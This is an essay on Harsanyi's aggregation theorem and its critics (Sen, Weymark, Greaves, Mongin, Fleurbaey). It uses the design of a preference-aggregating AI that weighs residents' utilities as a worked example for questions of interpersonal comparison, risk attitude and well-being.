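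Observers can differ about that. Broome illustrates what Harsanyi called an extended preference with someone who would prefer to be Antony rather than Cleopatra, and plenty of people would prefer the reverse. If comparisons rest on extended preferences and these conflict, somebody has to combine them. Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Aggregating extended preferences*, show that this leads to a problem related to Arrow's theorem. They don't regard the project as hopeless, and recommend looking for rules that violate the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Still, to find Ruth's and Sam's weights from extended preferences, designers would first have to decide how much each observer's opinion counts.

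Harsanyi had a further reply for cases where the facts don't settle how people's utilities compare. In a 1955 passage that Gustafsson and Kowalczyk quote, he drew an analogy with statistics. A rational person has to act as if they assigned a probability to every hypothesis, even if there is too little evidence to do so objectively. Similarly, a rational and impartial person must "act as if he made quantitative interpersonal comparisons of utility". This is right about any AI that satisfies the premises. If it is indifferent between planting trees for Ruth and planting them for Sam, it acts as if one unit of her utility were worth 0.8 of a unit of his. But the fact that the AI must act as if it made some comparison doesn't determine which weights it should use.

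### Broome's answer: the ethical judgment comes first

On Broome's view in *Weighing Goods* (1991), to judge that it would be better to give the trees to Sam is already to judge that he would benefit more. Most people assume instead that we first find out who would benefit more and then decide what to do. Broome thinks there is no earlier, purely factual measurement on which to base the ethical judgment. The meaning we give to amounts of people's good ensures that their total is the general good.

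If Broome is right, the objection about weighted utilitarianism no longer applies. The town that counted Sam's well-being three times seemed biased because we were measuring everyone's well-being on a shared scale. On Broome's view, if it is better to give Sam one unit on that scale than to give Ruth two, then we mismeasured the units, and Sam's one was worth more than Ruth's two. Once we measure them correctly, the weights are equal.

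On this view, a society that ignores a minority's suffering can't justify itself by announcing that the minority doesn't suffer much. Broome applies Harsanyi's theorem to what is actually better, and a society can be wrong about that. If its ranking is mistaken, so are the comparisons of benefit we read off it. But this means that designers need to know which ranking is correct before they can find out how large anyone's benefit is, and they had hoped to use the benefits to find the ranking.

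Philosophers disagree about whether the theorem assumes that different people's utilities can be compared. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk report that Broome thought it did, while Richard Jeffrey thought in 1971 that such comparisons follow from the theorem. Jeffrey argued that we can derive a complete set of comparisons from everyone's personal preferences and a social ranking that is "judged to be fair". His argument depends heavily on that judgment of fairness, since an unfair ranking would yield an equally complete set.

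Nebel (2022), in *Aggregation Without Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-Being*, rejects both positions and sides with Harsanyi, who thought that a broadly utilitarian theory must be true even if no two people's well-being can be compared. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk agree that the theorem neither assumes nor implies such comparisons. On their reading, the formula adds up moral values, which the weights correlate with each person's own scale. Adding different people's goods directly would make no more sense than adding lengths to masses.

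The most accurate reading of the mathematics seems to be that a person's weight is a rate for converting their utility into moral value. Harsanyi's premises require only that each person's rate stay the same across all the prospects being compared. The theorem can therefore be true even though nobody knows how to compare Ruth's utility with Sam's.

### Conventions for a common scale

Designers who cannot settle the comparisons might adopt a convention instead. They could set everyone's worst option to 0 and best option to 1. They could rescale everyone's utilities to have the same variance across the options. Or they could follow the nineteenth-century economist Francis Edgeworth and count the smallest difference in pleasure that each person can notice as one unit. Ng defends interpersonal comparisons using Edgeworth's unit in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*. Harsanyi's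 premises favor none of these conventions, because changing the unit of someone's scale has the same effect as changing their weight, and any positive weights satisfy the premises.

The choice of convention can change the result. Suppose the town has four projects to choose from.

| | Trees | Pond | Stage | Statue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Sam | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Sum with equal ranges | 1 | 1.1 | 1 | 0 |
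| Sum with equal variances | 2.38 | 2.24 | 2 | 0 |

The pond wins if Ruth's and Sam's utilities are scaled to have equal ranges, but the trees win if they are scaled to have equal variances. Three of the four projects leave Ruth at or near the bottom of her scale, so her utilities vary less than Sam's, and equalizing the variances stretches her scale more than his.

Each convention also carries an ethical assumption. If the worst thing on the list is an ugly statue for Ruth and a flooded house for Sam, equal ranges make avoiding the statue and avoiding the flood equally important, provided that each resident's best option is only slightly better than having nothing happen. Edgeworth's unit avoids this, but Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that it makes a more sensitive person gain more from the same rise in income. (It also measures pleasure, and a person's noticeable steps need not match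 the spacing of their VNM utilities, in which case no choice of unit will bring the two into line.)

### What AlexMennen conceded

Commenters on AlexMennen's post made much the same point in the early discussion of Friendly AI. One reader thought that many people with the skills or money to build such an AI believed they deserved more than a one seven-billionth share of the future, and would therefore avoid any such scheme. AlexMennen answered that they could insist on a way of normalizing utilities that was blatantly biased toward themselves. This would cause no problem in theory, since "there is no objective way to define an unbiased normalization anyway", but it would in practice if everybody did the same.

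AlexMennen conceded more about utility monsters, after first denying that they were a problem at all. That denial relied on an encyclopedia article that wrongly defined them as beings who benefit more from each extra resource the more they already have. After the definition was corrected, AlexMennen answered that a small coefficient on the monster's utility would stop it from dominating the sum.

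Suppose the coefficient is one in a thousand. The AI will refuse to take 1 unit from everyone else to give the monster 900, but it will take 1 unit to give the monster 1,100. It will also take a million units to give the monster 1.1 billion, because a weighted sum uses the same ratio for small and enormous sacrifices. Someone in the thread proposed also bounding everyone's normalized utilities, which would limit how much the monster can gain.

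So people who feared utility monsters can accept the theorem and still have most of what they wanted. But it is hard to say what the small coefficient on the monster's utility does, because that depends on whether there is a fact about how one person's gains compare with another's. If there is no such fact, nobody is a utility monster, and the large numbers came from an unfortunate choice of scale. If there is, and the monster really does gain a thousand times as much as anyone else, the coefficient discounts its well-being, which may be the right policy but isn't utilitarian.

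AlexMennen also raised a case in which equal weights seem unfair even with a shared scale. An egoist cares only about his own happiness, e. An altruist cares about the average of his happiness and her own, so her utility is (e + a)/2. Adding the two utilities gives

e + (e + a)/2 = 1.5e + 0.5a,

which counts the egoist's happiness three times as much as the altruist's. AlexMennen suggested giving the altruist extra weight, and added that one could argue for using her utility function alone. In fact nothing less will make the two count equally. Any positive weight on the egoist's function adds to the coefficient of e and not to that of a.

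Another commenter replaced the altruist with a "maltruist", whose utility is half the difference between her own happiness and the egoist's. Weighting the two utilities equally then gives each person's happiness a weight of 0.5, so the maltruist's happiness counts as much as the egoist's, whereas the altruist's had counted for less. The commenter thought that arguments about how to set the weights belong to "an entirely different realm from this result", and that people who resist the conclusion that an AI should maximize a weighted sum really care about those arguments.

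### How much guidance is left

The theorem still rules out some designs that might look sensible. One of AlexMennen's readers imagined Alice and Bob choosing which cancer to cure:

| | Cure for prostate cancer | Cure for breast cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 10 | 15 |
| Bob | 100 | 150 |

Alice and Bob would both rather cure breast cancer. Now suppose that the AI gives Alice's opinion double weight on breast cancer, which mostly affects women, and Bob's double weight on prostate cancer. The prostate cancer cure scores 10 + (2 × 100) = 210 and the breast cancer cure scores (2 × 15) + 150 = 180, so the AI chooses the prostate cancer cure against both their preferences. The weighted sum requires each person's weight to stay the same across subjects, so the AI can't give extra weight to whoever has more at stake in each one.

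As in Armstrong's games, the designers have to settle the exchange rate between Ruth and Sam only once. For n people they need n − 1 such rates, and the others follow from these. If they judge that a unit of utility for Ruth is worth two for Sam, and that a unit for Sam is worth three for Tom, then a unit for Ruth must be worth six for Tom.

None of this determines what the first rate should be. Whenever one option is better for Ruth and the other is better for Sam, some positive weights favor her option and others favor his. Two teams could accept all of Harsanyi's premises, agree about everyone's preferences and all the probabilities, and still build AIs that plant the trees on different streets. If Sam asks why the trees went to Ruth, the team whose AI chose her street has to defend the rate at which it exchanged his utility for hers, because the theorem doesn't supply that rate.

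## Does the theorem add up well-being or something else?

Suppose everyone in town accepts the designers' exchange rate between Ruth's utility and Sam's, and the AI ranks options by an equally weighted sum of VNM utilities. This sum is the utilitarian's total only if each person's VNM utility measures how well that person's life goes, including which outcomes are better for that person and by how much. If one change raises Ruth's utility twice as much as another, it must also do her twice as much good.

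Harsanyi assumed that his theorem adds up well-being, and so did some distinguished readers. Greaves quotes the economist Paul Samuelson, who called the theorems "the resurrection for ethics of additive hedonism". Sen and Weymark thought that Harsanyi had given no reason to believe this assumption. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk report that Broome calls their complaint "the standard objection" to Harsanyi's case. A convinced utilitarian could make it too, and Mongin and Pivato distinguish it from the ethical objections to utilitarianism itself.

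### Sen's objection

Sen (1976), in *Welfare Inequalities and Rawlsian Axiomatics*, doubted that a society's ranking has to satisfy the VNM axioms, but assumed for the sake of argument that it does. Society's VNM utility must then be a weighted sum of people's VNM utilities, which he called "V-values". V-values help predict people's choices under uncertainty. But someone who says that social welfare is not a simple sum of individual welfares may have other numbers in mind, and Harsanyi's argument does not require them to use V-values instead.

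Sen illustrated this with an imaginary conversation about two social states, x and y. Person 1 is worse off than person 2 in both, and the gap between them is wider in y. One speaker asks the other to put a number on each person's welfare in each state, and later also learns the V-values.

| | Person 1 in x | Person 2 in x | Total for x | Person 1 in y | Person 2 in y | Total for y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
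| Welfare | 2 | 5 | 7 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| V-values | 4 | 7 | 11 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The questioner expects the other speaker to recommend y, which has higher total welfare, but the speaker recommends x. The speaker explains that such choices violate the VNM axioms on Saturdays but satisfy them on Sundays. So on Sundays there must be V-values with a higher total for x. These differ from the welfare numbers because they also reflect the speaker's attitude to how welfare is distributed. The questioner is glad that the speaker is a utilitarian about V-values on Sundays, and the speaker's reply implies that the questioner is easily pleased.

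The speaker rejects utilitarianism about welfare all weekend, and the Sunday arithmetic is only that rejection expressed as a sum. Sen concluded that whether to be a utilitarian is an important moral question, and that nobody can settle it by defining utilities so that they can only be added.

He was blunter a year later in a reply to Harsanyi, *Non-Linear Social Welfare Functions* (1977), where he wrote that the theorem yields "only linearity". In 1986 he explained what he thought was missing. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, quote his remark that "there is no independent concept of individual utilities" of which social welfare turns out to be the sum. Bentham thought that pleasures and pains came in different sizes, and then proposed to add them up. Harsanyi's numbers, on Sen's account, have no meaning apart from their use in predicting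 choices between lotteries. (Sen was writing about the Impartial Observer Theorem, but Fleurbaey and Mongin think that the remark applies equally to the Aggregation Theorem.)

### One choice on three scales

The V-values in Sen's conversation come from one speaker's moral views about everybody's position, whereas those in the Aggregation Theorem come from each person's own choices between gambles. Any difference in spacing between VNM utility and well-being must therefore come from people's attitudes to risk.

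To see how much this can matter, suppose well-being has its own scale, on which Ruth's and Sam's levels can be compared. Option E gives each of them a well-being of 4, while Option U gives Ruth 9 and Sam 0.

| | E (Ruth, Sam) | U (Ruth, Sam) | Higher sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-being | 4, 4 | 9, 0 | U, by 9 to 8 |
| VNM utility, if it is the square root of well-being | 2, 2 | 3, 0 | E, by 4 to 3 |
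| VNM utility, if it is the square of well-being | 16, 16 | 81, 0 | U, by 81 to 32 |

People whose VNM utility is the square root of their well-being are cautious. If Ruth is one of them, she would give up a guaranteed well-being of 4 for a gamble between 9 and 0 only if the chance of getting 9 were at least two in three, because her utility is 3 at 9 and 2 at 4, and 2/3 × 3 = 2. If her utility is the square of her well-being, she is bold, and a chance of about 20% is enough. If her utility equals her well-being, she would need a chance of at least 4/9, or about 44%.

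The coin-toss argument about the park and the pool gives the same result. Let U′ be the same as U except that Sam gets the 9 and Ruth the 0. An AI that is indifferent between U and U′ must also be indifferent between either one and a coin toss between the two. If Ruth and Sam are cautious, the toss is worth 1.5 to each and E is worth 2, so they both prefer E. By the Pareto condition, the AI must prefer E to the toss, and therefore to U. If they are bold, the toss is worth 40.5 to each and E is worth 16, so the AI must prefer U to E.

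All of Harsanyi's premises hold in both cases. When everyone is cautious in this way, the AI ranks outcomes by the sum of the square roots of people's well-being, a formula a prioritarian might use. So the theorem is compatible with prioritarianism about well-being, but it is equally compatible with giving extra importance to gains for people who are already well off, which few people defend.

In both cases, though, it is incompatible with utilitarianism about well-being. An AI that ranks outcomes by total well-being puts both U and U′ above E, because 9 is more than 8, so it also puts the coin toss above E. If Ruth and Sam are cautious, they both prefer E to the toss, so the AI violates the Pareto condition. If they are bold, the conflict appears when we compare the toss with an outcome that gives each of them 5, because the AI prefers that outcome while they both prefer the toss. Greaves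 concludes more generally that if well-being has a definite scale of its own, and that scale does not match VNM utility, then Harsanyi's premises imply that utilitarianism is false, even in its weighted form.

### Weymark's version

The objection so far depends on people's well-being having definite numbers. Weymark gave a more formal version in 1991 that doesn't. A person's expected VNM utility represents how she ranks lotteries, but so does any strictly increasing function of it. For example, if her expected utilities are all positive, their squares rank the lotteries in the same order.

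Suppose we use such scores for everybody, with rᵢ(p) = fᵢ(Uᵢ(p)), where fᵢ is the increasing function we chose for person i. If we have already built the weights into the utility scales, the group's ranking becomes

f₁⁻¹(r₁(p)) + … + fₙ⁻¹(rₙ(p)),

where fᵢ⁻¹ undoes fᵢ. This usually isn't a sum of people's scores, although it ranks every lottery exactly as before.

For cautious Ruth and Sam, squaring a lottery's expected utility gives the certain level of well-being that each would find as good as the lottery. The toss between 9 and 0 has an expected utility of 1.5, so each finds it as good as a certain 2.25. If we use these scores for every lottery, the AI ranks lotteries by √r₁ + √r₂. It makes the same choices as an AI that adds up VNM utilities, but its formula now looks prioritarian. Weymark concluded that we should attach no significance to whether the formula is linear, because it is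 linear only when we use VNM utilities, and "the use of such representations is arbitrary".

Calling the VNM scale "arbitrary" seems too strong, because it is the only scale, apart from the choice of zero and unit, on which the value of a lottery is always the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' values. But a scale can be convenient for calculating with lotteries without measuring how good people's lives are. Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, later accepted that he and Sen had ignored a feature of expected utility theory that Broome and Mathias Risse pointed out, though he did not think their proposal rescues Harsanyi.

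To read Harsanyi's sum as a sum of well-being, we need an additional assumption about each person, that

wᵢ = cᵢuᵢ + dᵢ

for some positive number cᵢ and some number dᵢ, where wᵢ is the person's well-being in an outcome and uᵢ is their VNM utility for it. Harsanyi's premises guarantee at most that the two agree about which outcomes are better for the person. Fleurbaey and Mongin, who propose further premises to close the gap, separate this point, which they credit to Sen, from what they call Weymark's reminder that VNM utility is only one of many ways to represent a ranking of lotteries. Sen's point is the more important one for them, and it is also the harder one to answer. Someone might persuade us that VNM utility is the natural way to represent choices under risk, and we could still ask whether it measures well-being.

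### Does risk aversion already account for equality?

In *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, AlexMennen answered egalitarians by arguing that people's risk aversion already accounts for equality. The argument works well for money. If an extra €100 does more for people when they are poor, they will turn down some gambles on money even at favorable odds, and the sum of their utilities will tend to be higher when they have similar amounts. An AI that maximizes the sum therefore needs no separate reason to spread money more evenly.

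But many people who want a term for equality are thinking of how well people's lives go. In the choice between E and U, AlexMennen's argument gives them what they want only if Ruth and Sam are cautious about well-being itself. If VNM utility equals well-being, the AI picks U and gives E no extra weight for being equal. If Ruth and Sam are bold, it picks U by a wide margin. So how much the AI favors the worse off depends on how willing the people it serves are to take risks. If a cautious town grew bolder over the years, its AI would start to concentrate benefits on fewer people, even if nobody there had come to think inequality mattered less.

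A defender could answer that this is right, because bold people would choose the coin toss over E for themselves. That is a good answer if there really is a toss. But if the AI simply picks U, Sam gets nothing because he would have accepted a gamble, even though nobody offered him one.

A stranger result follows if people differ in their attitudes to risk. Suppose Ruth is cautious and Sam is bold, and the designers rescale both people's utilities to run from 0 to 1.

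| Well-being | 0 | 4 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth's utility | 0 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Sam's utility | 0 | 0.20 | 1 |

If Ruth and Sam are both at 0 and the AI can raise one of them to 4, it helps Ruth. If both are at 4 and it can raise one to 9, it helps Sam, because his utility would rise by 0.80 and Ruth's by only 0.33. A utilitarian about well-being would be indifferent in both cases. So would a prioritarian, who cares how badly off people are but not who they are. Giving Sam's utility more weight could make the AI indifferent in the first case, but it would then favor him even more strongly in the second. Harsanyi's sum therefore matches the prioritarian's formula only if everyone has the same attitude to risks with their well-being.

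AlexMennen warns that twice as much utility need not be twice as much goodness. If so, the AI is utilitarian only in the form of its calculation. It gives each person a number and adds the numbers up, so a given rise in one person's number counts for the same amount whatever the others have. But it may choose E over U even though U contains more well-being, whereas a utilitarian would choose U for that reason. This is a problem for anyone who calls the AI utilitarian, but not for the post, which argues for a weighted sum of utilities and makes no claim about total well-being.

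### Harsanyi's replies

Harsanyi attacked Sen's ideas about inequality in 1975, before Sen published the conversation about x and y. He took Sen to be proposing that social welfare depends on the spread of people's utilities as well as their average. Sen's article quotes Harsanyi as saying that this resembles the idea that a lottery ticket's utility depends on some measure of risk as well as on its expected utility.

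A cautious person cares how widely the money prizes in a lottery are spread, so she might take €50 for certain over an even chance of €0 or €120. But the VNM utilities of those prizes already reflect her caution, so if we subtract something for risk, we count her caution twice. Harsanyi thought Sen was making the same mistake about inequality when he took a relationship that holds only for money and applied it to utility.

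The analogy is correct for VNM utilities, and Sen agreed with it. He called the theory Harsanyi attributed to him "a figment of Harsanyi's imagination", and wrote that it would be "grotesque" to propose a nonlinear function of VNM utilities. Sen's remarks about inequality concerned welfare. Harsanyi's criticism applies to them only if welfare and VNM utility are the same, which was the point in dispute.

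Harsanyi also said that anyone who thought the sum was not egalitarian enough should give up the Pareto condition rather than the axioms of rational choice. This is sensible advice for people who mind inequality in VNM utility. But people who mind inequality in well-being may not need to give up either, since the AI chose E under these premises when Ruth and Sam were cautious.

In 1977 Harsanyi replied to the passage about V-values. He wrote that if individual and social choices satisfy the axioms, then on Sen's own view we should act as good utilitarians by always choosing the policy that maximizes a particular weighted sum of VNM utilities. But we should also refuse, on this view, to call these utilities a measure of anyone's welfare. Harsanyi could not see what we would gain from this "rather elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation".

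Greaves, who quotes the exchange, thinks Harsanyi clearly failed to grasp Sen's point. But Harsanyi was right that if an AI already has everyone's VNM utilities and maximizes their sum, it will do the same things whatever we call those utilities. The name matters when somebody uses the theorem to justify a different AI. Suppose designers measure well-being with satisfaction questionnaires, build an AI that maximizes the total, and cite Harsanyi in its defense. If the questionnaires are accurate and people are cautious about well-being, this AI will rank the coin toss above E even though everyone prefers E, which Harsanyi's premises forbid.

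### Greaves's defense

Greaves nevertheless argues that Harsanyi was right not to grasp the point. She starts from two views about what gives a concept its meaning. Operationalists hold that a concept has definite content only if it comes with a procedure for measuring it. Choices between gambles provide such a procedure for VNM utility, so an operationalist would think "how much better" could only refer to VNM utility. Sen took the opposite view, which Greaves calls primitivism. In his conversation, the questioner complains that the welfare numbers have no connection with observed behavior, and the other speaker replies that they reflect introspection.

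She rejects both operationalism and primitivism. Physicists cannot measure mass without relying on other theoretical notions, such as force, so operationalism would make "mass" meaningless. Primitivism is too permissive. If someone asks whether the Prime Minister's house is blorg, and insists that introspection can reveal the answer, we should suspect there is nothing to find out.

She herself suggests that "well-being" had a meaning, but not one exact enough for utilitarianism. She compares it to the size of boxes. Suppose someone moving cubic packages into a storeroom asks whether a package twice as big as another needs a doorway twice as wide. If "twice as big" means twice the side length, it does. If it means twice the area of each face, the doorway must be about 1.41 times as wide, and if it means twice the volume, about 1.26 times. We all know which of two cubes is bigger, but the way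 we use "big" doesn't determine which cube is twice as big. It would be a mistake to look for the true answer, and quite reasonable to pick a meaning and carry on.

Greaves thinks that talk of well-being was in a similar state before the 1940s. She grants for the sake of argument that people agreed on which lives were better. They also made some judgments about amounts, for instance that a hundred dollars does more for someone when they are poor than when they are comfortably off. But these judgments are compatible with many different scales of well-being. Broome had already written, in a passage she quotes, that we probably have no clear intuitive concept of good that is quantitative in the way utilitarianism requires.

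If this is right, the example of E and U assumed the point in dispute by starting with well-being levels of 4 and 9. Suppose we know only that Ruth is better off in U than in E, and that she would exchange E for a two-in-three chance of U and a one-in-three chance of Sam's outcome of 0. We could describe her well-being as 4 in E and 9 in U and call her cautious, or we could equally describe it as 2 and 3, in which case she isn't cautious. On the second description, total well-being is higher in E, and Harsanyi's sum is the same as the utilitarian's total.

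Harsanyi can then stipulate that amounts of well-being have the same spacing as VNM utility. Sen and Weymark would say that this changes the subject. Greaves replies that a stipulation changes the subject only if it conflicts with what the word already meant. It would be cheating to define "the eradication of poverty" as having a powerful particle accelerator and then claim to have achieved it. But after Einstein, physicists had to decide whether "mass" would mean rest mass, which is the same at every speed, or relativistic mass, which increases with speed. Both fitted the older use of the word about equally well, so either choice made the word more precise without abandoning its earlier meaning. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had compared utility to temperature, which at first only ranked things from cold to hot and acquired a definite spacing as the science of heat developed.

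Given Harsanyi's stipulation, his premises imply weighted utilitarianism, though the stipulation doesn't fix the weights. If "well-being" already had the VNM spacing, his premises would imply the same thing without any stipulation. Sen and Weymark would have been right to complain only if "well-being" already had some other definite spacing.

Greaves thinks this last possibility is the least plausible. A good interpretation of a word should make sense of what people used it to say and pick out a reasonably natural quantity. The VNM scale does well on the first standard because it comes from judgments about which risks are worth taking for which gains, so it has some connection with how important the gains are (a point she traces to William Vickrey in 1945). The square of VNM utility, or any other function chosen at random, seems less natural. She calls this part of the argument inconclusive.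 But she is confident that the dispute is only about the meaning of a word, and describes the critics' objection as "a semantic storm in a teacup".

### Does well-being have a scale of its own?

To refute Greaves, someone would need a way to measure amounts of well-being without relying on gambles, and a reason to think this method measures how good a life is.

Ruth's choices between gambles aren't enough to determine her well-being, because they fit levels of 4 and 9 if she is cautious about risk and levels of 2 and 3 if she isn't.

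Decision theorists have disagreed about this from the beginning. Quiggin (2002), in *Expected utility*, recalls that Savage warned readers not to confuse VNM utility with an older notion of utility in situations without risk. This warning gives Sen's supporters only limited support, because Savage also described the older notion as "now almost obsolete". Arrow called cardinal utility under certainty "a meaningless concept". Maurice Allais, the most prominent critic of expected utility theory, disagreed with Savage and Arrow.

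Greaves knows of three attempts to find a separate scale. One assumes that well-being is happiness, and that there are only finitely many distinguishable degrees of happiness between any two, so we can count the steps. If Ruth would pass through four steps on the way from her worst state to her state in E, and nine on the way to her state in U, then the numbers 4 and 9 have a meaning independent of her gambles, and we can test whether her gambles match them. But the steps may not be equally important. There might be many between two kinds of contentment that hardly differ in value, and very few between misery and relief.

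Another approach is to look for a physical quantity in the brain. If happiness turned out to depend on how many neurons of a certain type fire each second, or on the concentration of some hormone, we could use that quantity as the scale. Neuroscientists would have to find out whether such a quantity exists. Even if it does, we would still need a reason to think that doubling it makes a person's life go twice as well.

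The remaining attempt uses trade-offs. Suppose that the quality of a life depends on several things, such as health, housing and education, and that the rate at which Ruth should exchange health for housing doesn't depend on how much education she has, and likewise for the other combinations. Under some further conditions, we can score each of these things so that a better life always has a higher total, and only the zero and unit of the totals are arbitrary. The mathematics is the same as for VNM utility, with parts of a life in place of possible outcomes. Since this method doesn't involve risk, the resulting scale could differ from the one based on Ruth's gambles. But Greaves finds it implausible that trade-offs between goods like these are independent of the other goods. A large garden is worth much less to someone who is too ill to go outside, and good health may be worth more to someone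 with the education to make use of it.

No separate scale is generally accepted yet, which supports Greaves. But her claim about the past is weaker than her claim about the present, because Edgeworth, a classical utilitarian, did have a definite unit, the smallest noticeable difference in pleasure. In his case, Harsanyi's stipulation would replace one definite scale with another. Greaves could answer that Edgeworth was also stipulating his unit, and that other utilitarians were free to ignore it.

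Her defense also leaves prioritarians as free as Harsanyi to stipulate a scale, if nothing has settled the spacing of well-being. They could adopt the scale on which Ruth has 4 in E and 9 in U. If everyone has the same attitude to risk, the same premises would then imply that gains matter more to the total when they go to people who are worse off. Prioritarians would still rank the options as Harsanyi does, with E above U. So if someone prefers E to U because E is better for the worse-off person, the theorem cannot show that their reason is mistaken.

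Sen might take this as confirmation that the argument has little moral content. He thought an axiomatic defense of utilitarianism should start "somewhat more distant from the ultimate destination". But the premises do have moral content. They don't refer to sums, and they rule out moral positions that people hold, such as the view that an AI should prefer E to the coin toss even if Ruth and Sam would both rather have the toss. If Greaves is right, though, the theorem cannot determine which of the acceptable rankings deserve the name "utilitarian".

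Greaves's view has more trouble with what people say about risk. Suppose Ruth says that, compared with getting nothing, U would be more than twice as good for her as E, but that she would still take E for certain over an even chance of U or nothing. Most listeners would understand her, and some would approve. On Harsanyi's definition, she has contradicted herself, because if U is more than twice as good as E on a scale derived from her choices between gambles, she must prefer the even chance.

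Greaves could reply that Ruth has one of several possible scales in mind and that listeners go along with it, as they would if she said that one box was twice as big as another. But a stipulation makes a word more precise only if it leaves every settled truth about the word in place. If one of those truths is that people can sensibly be cautious about their own well-being, then Harsanyi has defined something other than well-being. Greaves does not list this claim about caution among the platitudes that an interpretation of well-being should respect, but an opponent would say that it belongs there, alongside the remark about a hundred dollars and the breadline.

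Even if Greaves wins this argument, designers who accept Harsanyi's definition can't give the AI just any measure of well-being. Suppose one of the friends choosing a restaurant scores three places 10, 5 and 0, but would rather have the middle one for certain than a coin toss between the other two. Her scores are not VNM utilities, so Harsanyi's theorem gives the group no reason to add them up.

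## Can stronger premises turn the theorem into a proof of utilitarianism?

Harsanyi's premises don't establish that the weights are equal on a shared scale or that the numbers being added measure well-being, and utilitarianism needs both. Several authors have added premises to supply one or both. Their proofs are valid, so each should be judged by how much its new premise assumes.

### One rule for every profile

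In 1986 Sen asked for a proof in which the weights don't depend on the utility functions being added, and in particular all equal 1. Mongin explains why we can't get this by adding a requirement of equal treatment to the 1955 theorem. Equal treatment means the ranking would stay the same if Ruth and Sam exchanged utility functions. But the 1955 theorem concerns a single profile of utility functions, so it has no implications for the ranking after an exchange.

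Mongin therefore considers a rule that takes any list of VNM utility functions, one for each person, and produces a ranking of lotteries. The ranking must be VNM-rational and satisfy strong Pareto. The rule must also satisfy a version of the independence of irrelevant alternatives, so that its ranking of two lotteries depends only on the utilities people get from those two. If there are at least three outcomes, these conditions imply that the rule ranks lotteries by a weighted sum of people's utilities, with the same weights for every list of utility functions. If the rule also satisfies anonymity, which requires that exchanging people's utility functions makes no difference to the ranking, the weights are equal.

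The proof first shows that the rule ignores everything about the options except people's utilities. If Ruth's and Sam's utilities for a park and a library match their utilities for hospital A and hospital B, the rule must rank the two pairs in the same way. So the rule just ranks lists of utilities, such as (1, 0) and (0, 0.8). Mixing two lotteries averages their lists, so by the VNM axioms the ranking must follow a weighted sum. Anonymity makes (1, 0) and (0, 1) equally good, which requires equal weights.

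One drawback is that anyone who follows the rule can't consider why people want things. A town that halves the weight it gives to the utility of anyone who enjoys other people's misfortunes can satisfy Harsanyi's 1955 premises, but it violates Mongin's.

The other drawback is that people's utilities must already be comparable. When the town had to plant trees on one street, the plain sum favored Ruth or Sam depending on the scale chosen for Sam's utilities. The result of an anonymous rule also depends on that scale, because the rule counts a change of scale as a change in how much Sam would gain.

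Mongin shows that if we forbid this by requiring the ranking to stay the same when we stretch one person's scale, the rule can give weight to only one person, which makes it a dictatorship. Suppose Ruth and Sam both have positive weights. We can find two options where Ruth's gain outweighs Sam's loss, and then multiply Sam's utilities by a number large enough to reverse the ranking, which violates the requirement.

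D'Aspremont and Mongin stay closer to Harsanyi by keeping everyone's preferences fixed and varying only the VNM scales that represent them. With a condition somewhat stronger than Pareto indifference, they again derive a weighted sum, and anonymity again makes it a plain sum. They also show that, in this setting, the independence axiom for the group is equivalent to a familiar comparability assumption. The ranking must stay the same if we multiply everyone's utilities by one common factor and add any constant to each person's. The group therefore compares gains and losses in a common unit and ignores who was better off initially. They conclude that Harsanyi's theorem is ethically no better and no worse than other derivations of utilitarianism, many of which assume this comparability openly.

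Mongin thinks the most defensible use of his theorem is to rule out certain views. Someone who accepts its premises cannot also give priority to whoever has the least VNM utility, or reject all comparisons between people. But he leaves open whether VNM utility measures how strongly people prefer one thing to another, and he thinks only a normative claim could settle this.

### A utilitarian who starts without risk

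Sen had complained that Harsanyi's theorem contains no independent concept of utility. Fleurbaey and Mongin supply one by imagining a classical utilitarian who ranks riskless outcomes by total well-being, w₁ + … + wₙ, with everyone's well-being on a shared scale. Apart from some technical conditions about continuity, they assume:

- Each person is VNM-rational, and their VNM utility puts riskless outcomes in the same order as their well-being, possibly with different spacing.
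- The outcomes are varied enough for people's levels of well-being to change independently of one another.
- There is some way to extend the utilitarian's ranking to lotteries that satisfies the VNM axioms and Pareto indifference.

They prove that each person's VNM utility must then have the same spacing as their well-being. So anyone who satisfies Harsanyi's conditions, utilitarian or not, must rank outcomes by a₁w₁ + … + aₙwₙ for some weights, which are positive under strong Pareto.

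Fleurbaey and Mongin use a theorem about functional equations, but a small example shows the idea. Harsanyi's theorem implies that the extended ranking follows a weighted sum of VNM utilities. On riskless outcomes, the ranking must also follow total well-being. Suppose Ruth and Sam both have a well-being of 4. If Ruth rises to 5 and Sam falls to 3, total well-being is still 8, so the weighted sum of VNM utilities must stay the same. Ruth's step from 4 to 5 therefore adds as much to that sum as Sam's step from 4 to 3 takes away.

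Now suppose Ruth starts at 5 and Sam at 4. If Ruth rises to 6 and Sam falls to 3, the total is again unchanged, so her step from 5 to 6 also adds as much as his step from 4 to 3 takes away. Ruth's two steps are therefore equal in VNM utility. The same reasoning applies to smaller steps and to Sam, so each person's VNM utility rises in a straight line with their well-being. Any other observer who satisfies Harsanyi's conditions uses a weighted sum of VNM utilities, and therefore a weighted sum of well-being.

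Fleurbaey and Mongin argue that their proof answers Sen without assuming what he disputes, because none of its premises implies by itself that the two spacings match. They contrast it with an earlier strategy of Mongin's, which added an axiom directly connecting differences in strength of preference with choices between gambles. They think that axiom is too close to the conclusion.

But the premise about extending the ranking is false if people are cautious about their well-being. As before, cautious Ruth and Sam each find a coin toss that gives one of them 9 and the other 0 as good as a certain 2.25 each. Total well-being is 9 however the coin lands, but 4.5 if each gets 2.25, so a VNM-rational extension must rank the toss higher, which violates Pareto indifference.

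Fleurbaey and Mongin defend the premise by arguing that it requires of the utilitarian only what Harsanyi requires of everyone. Harsanyi could not consistently reject it, and they know of no other utilitarian who would. This is a good argument to put to a utilitarian who already accepts expected utility theory and the Pareto condition. But a prioritarian could also accept Harsanyi's conditions, point to people's caution, and conclude that the utilitarian is the one who violates them.

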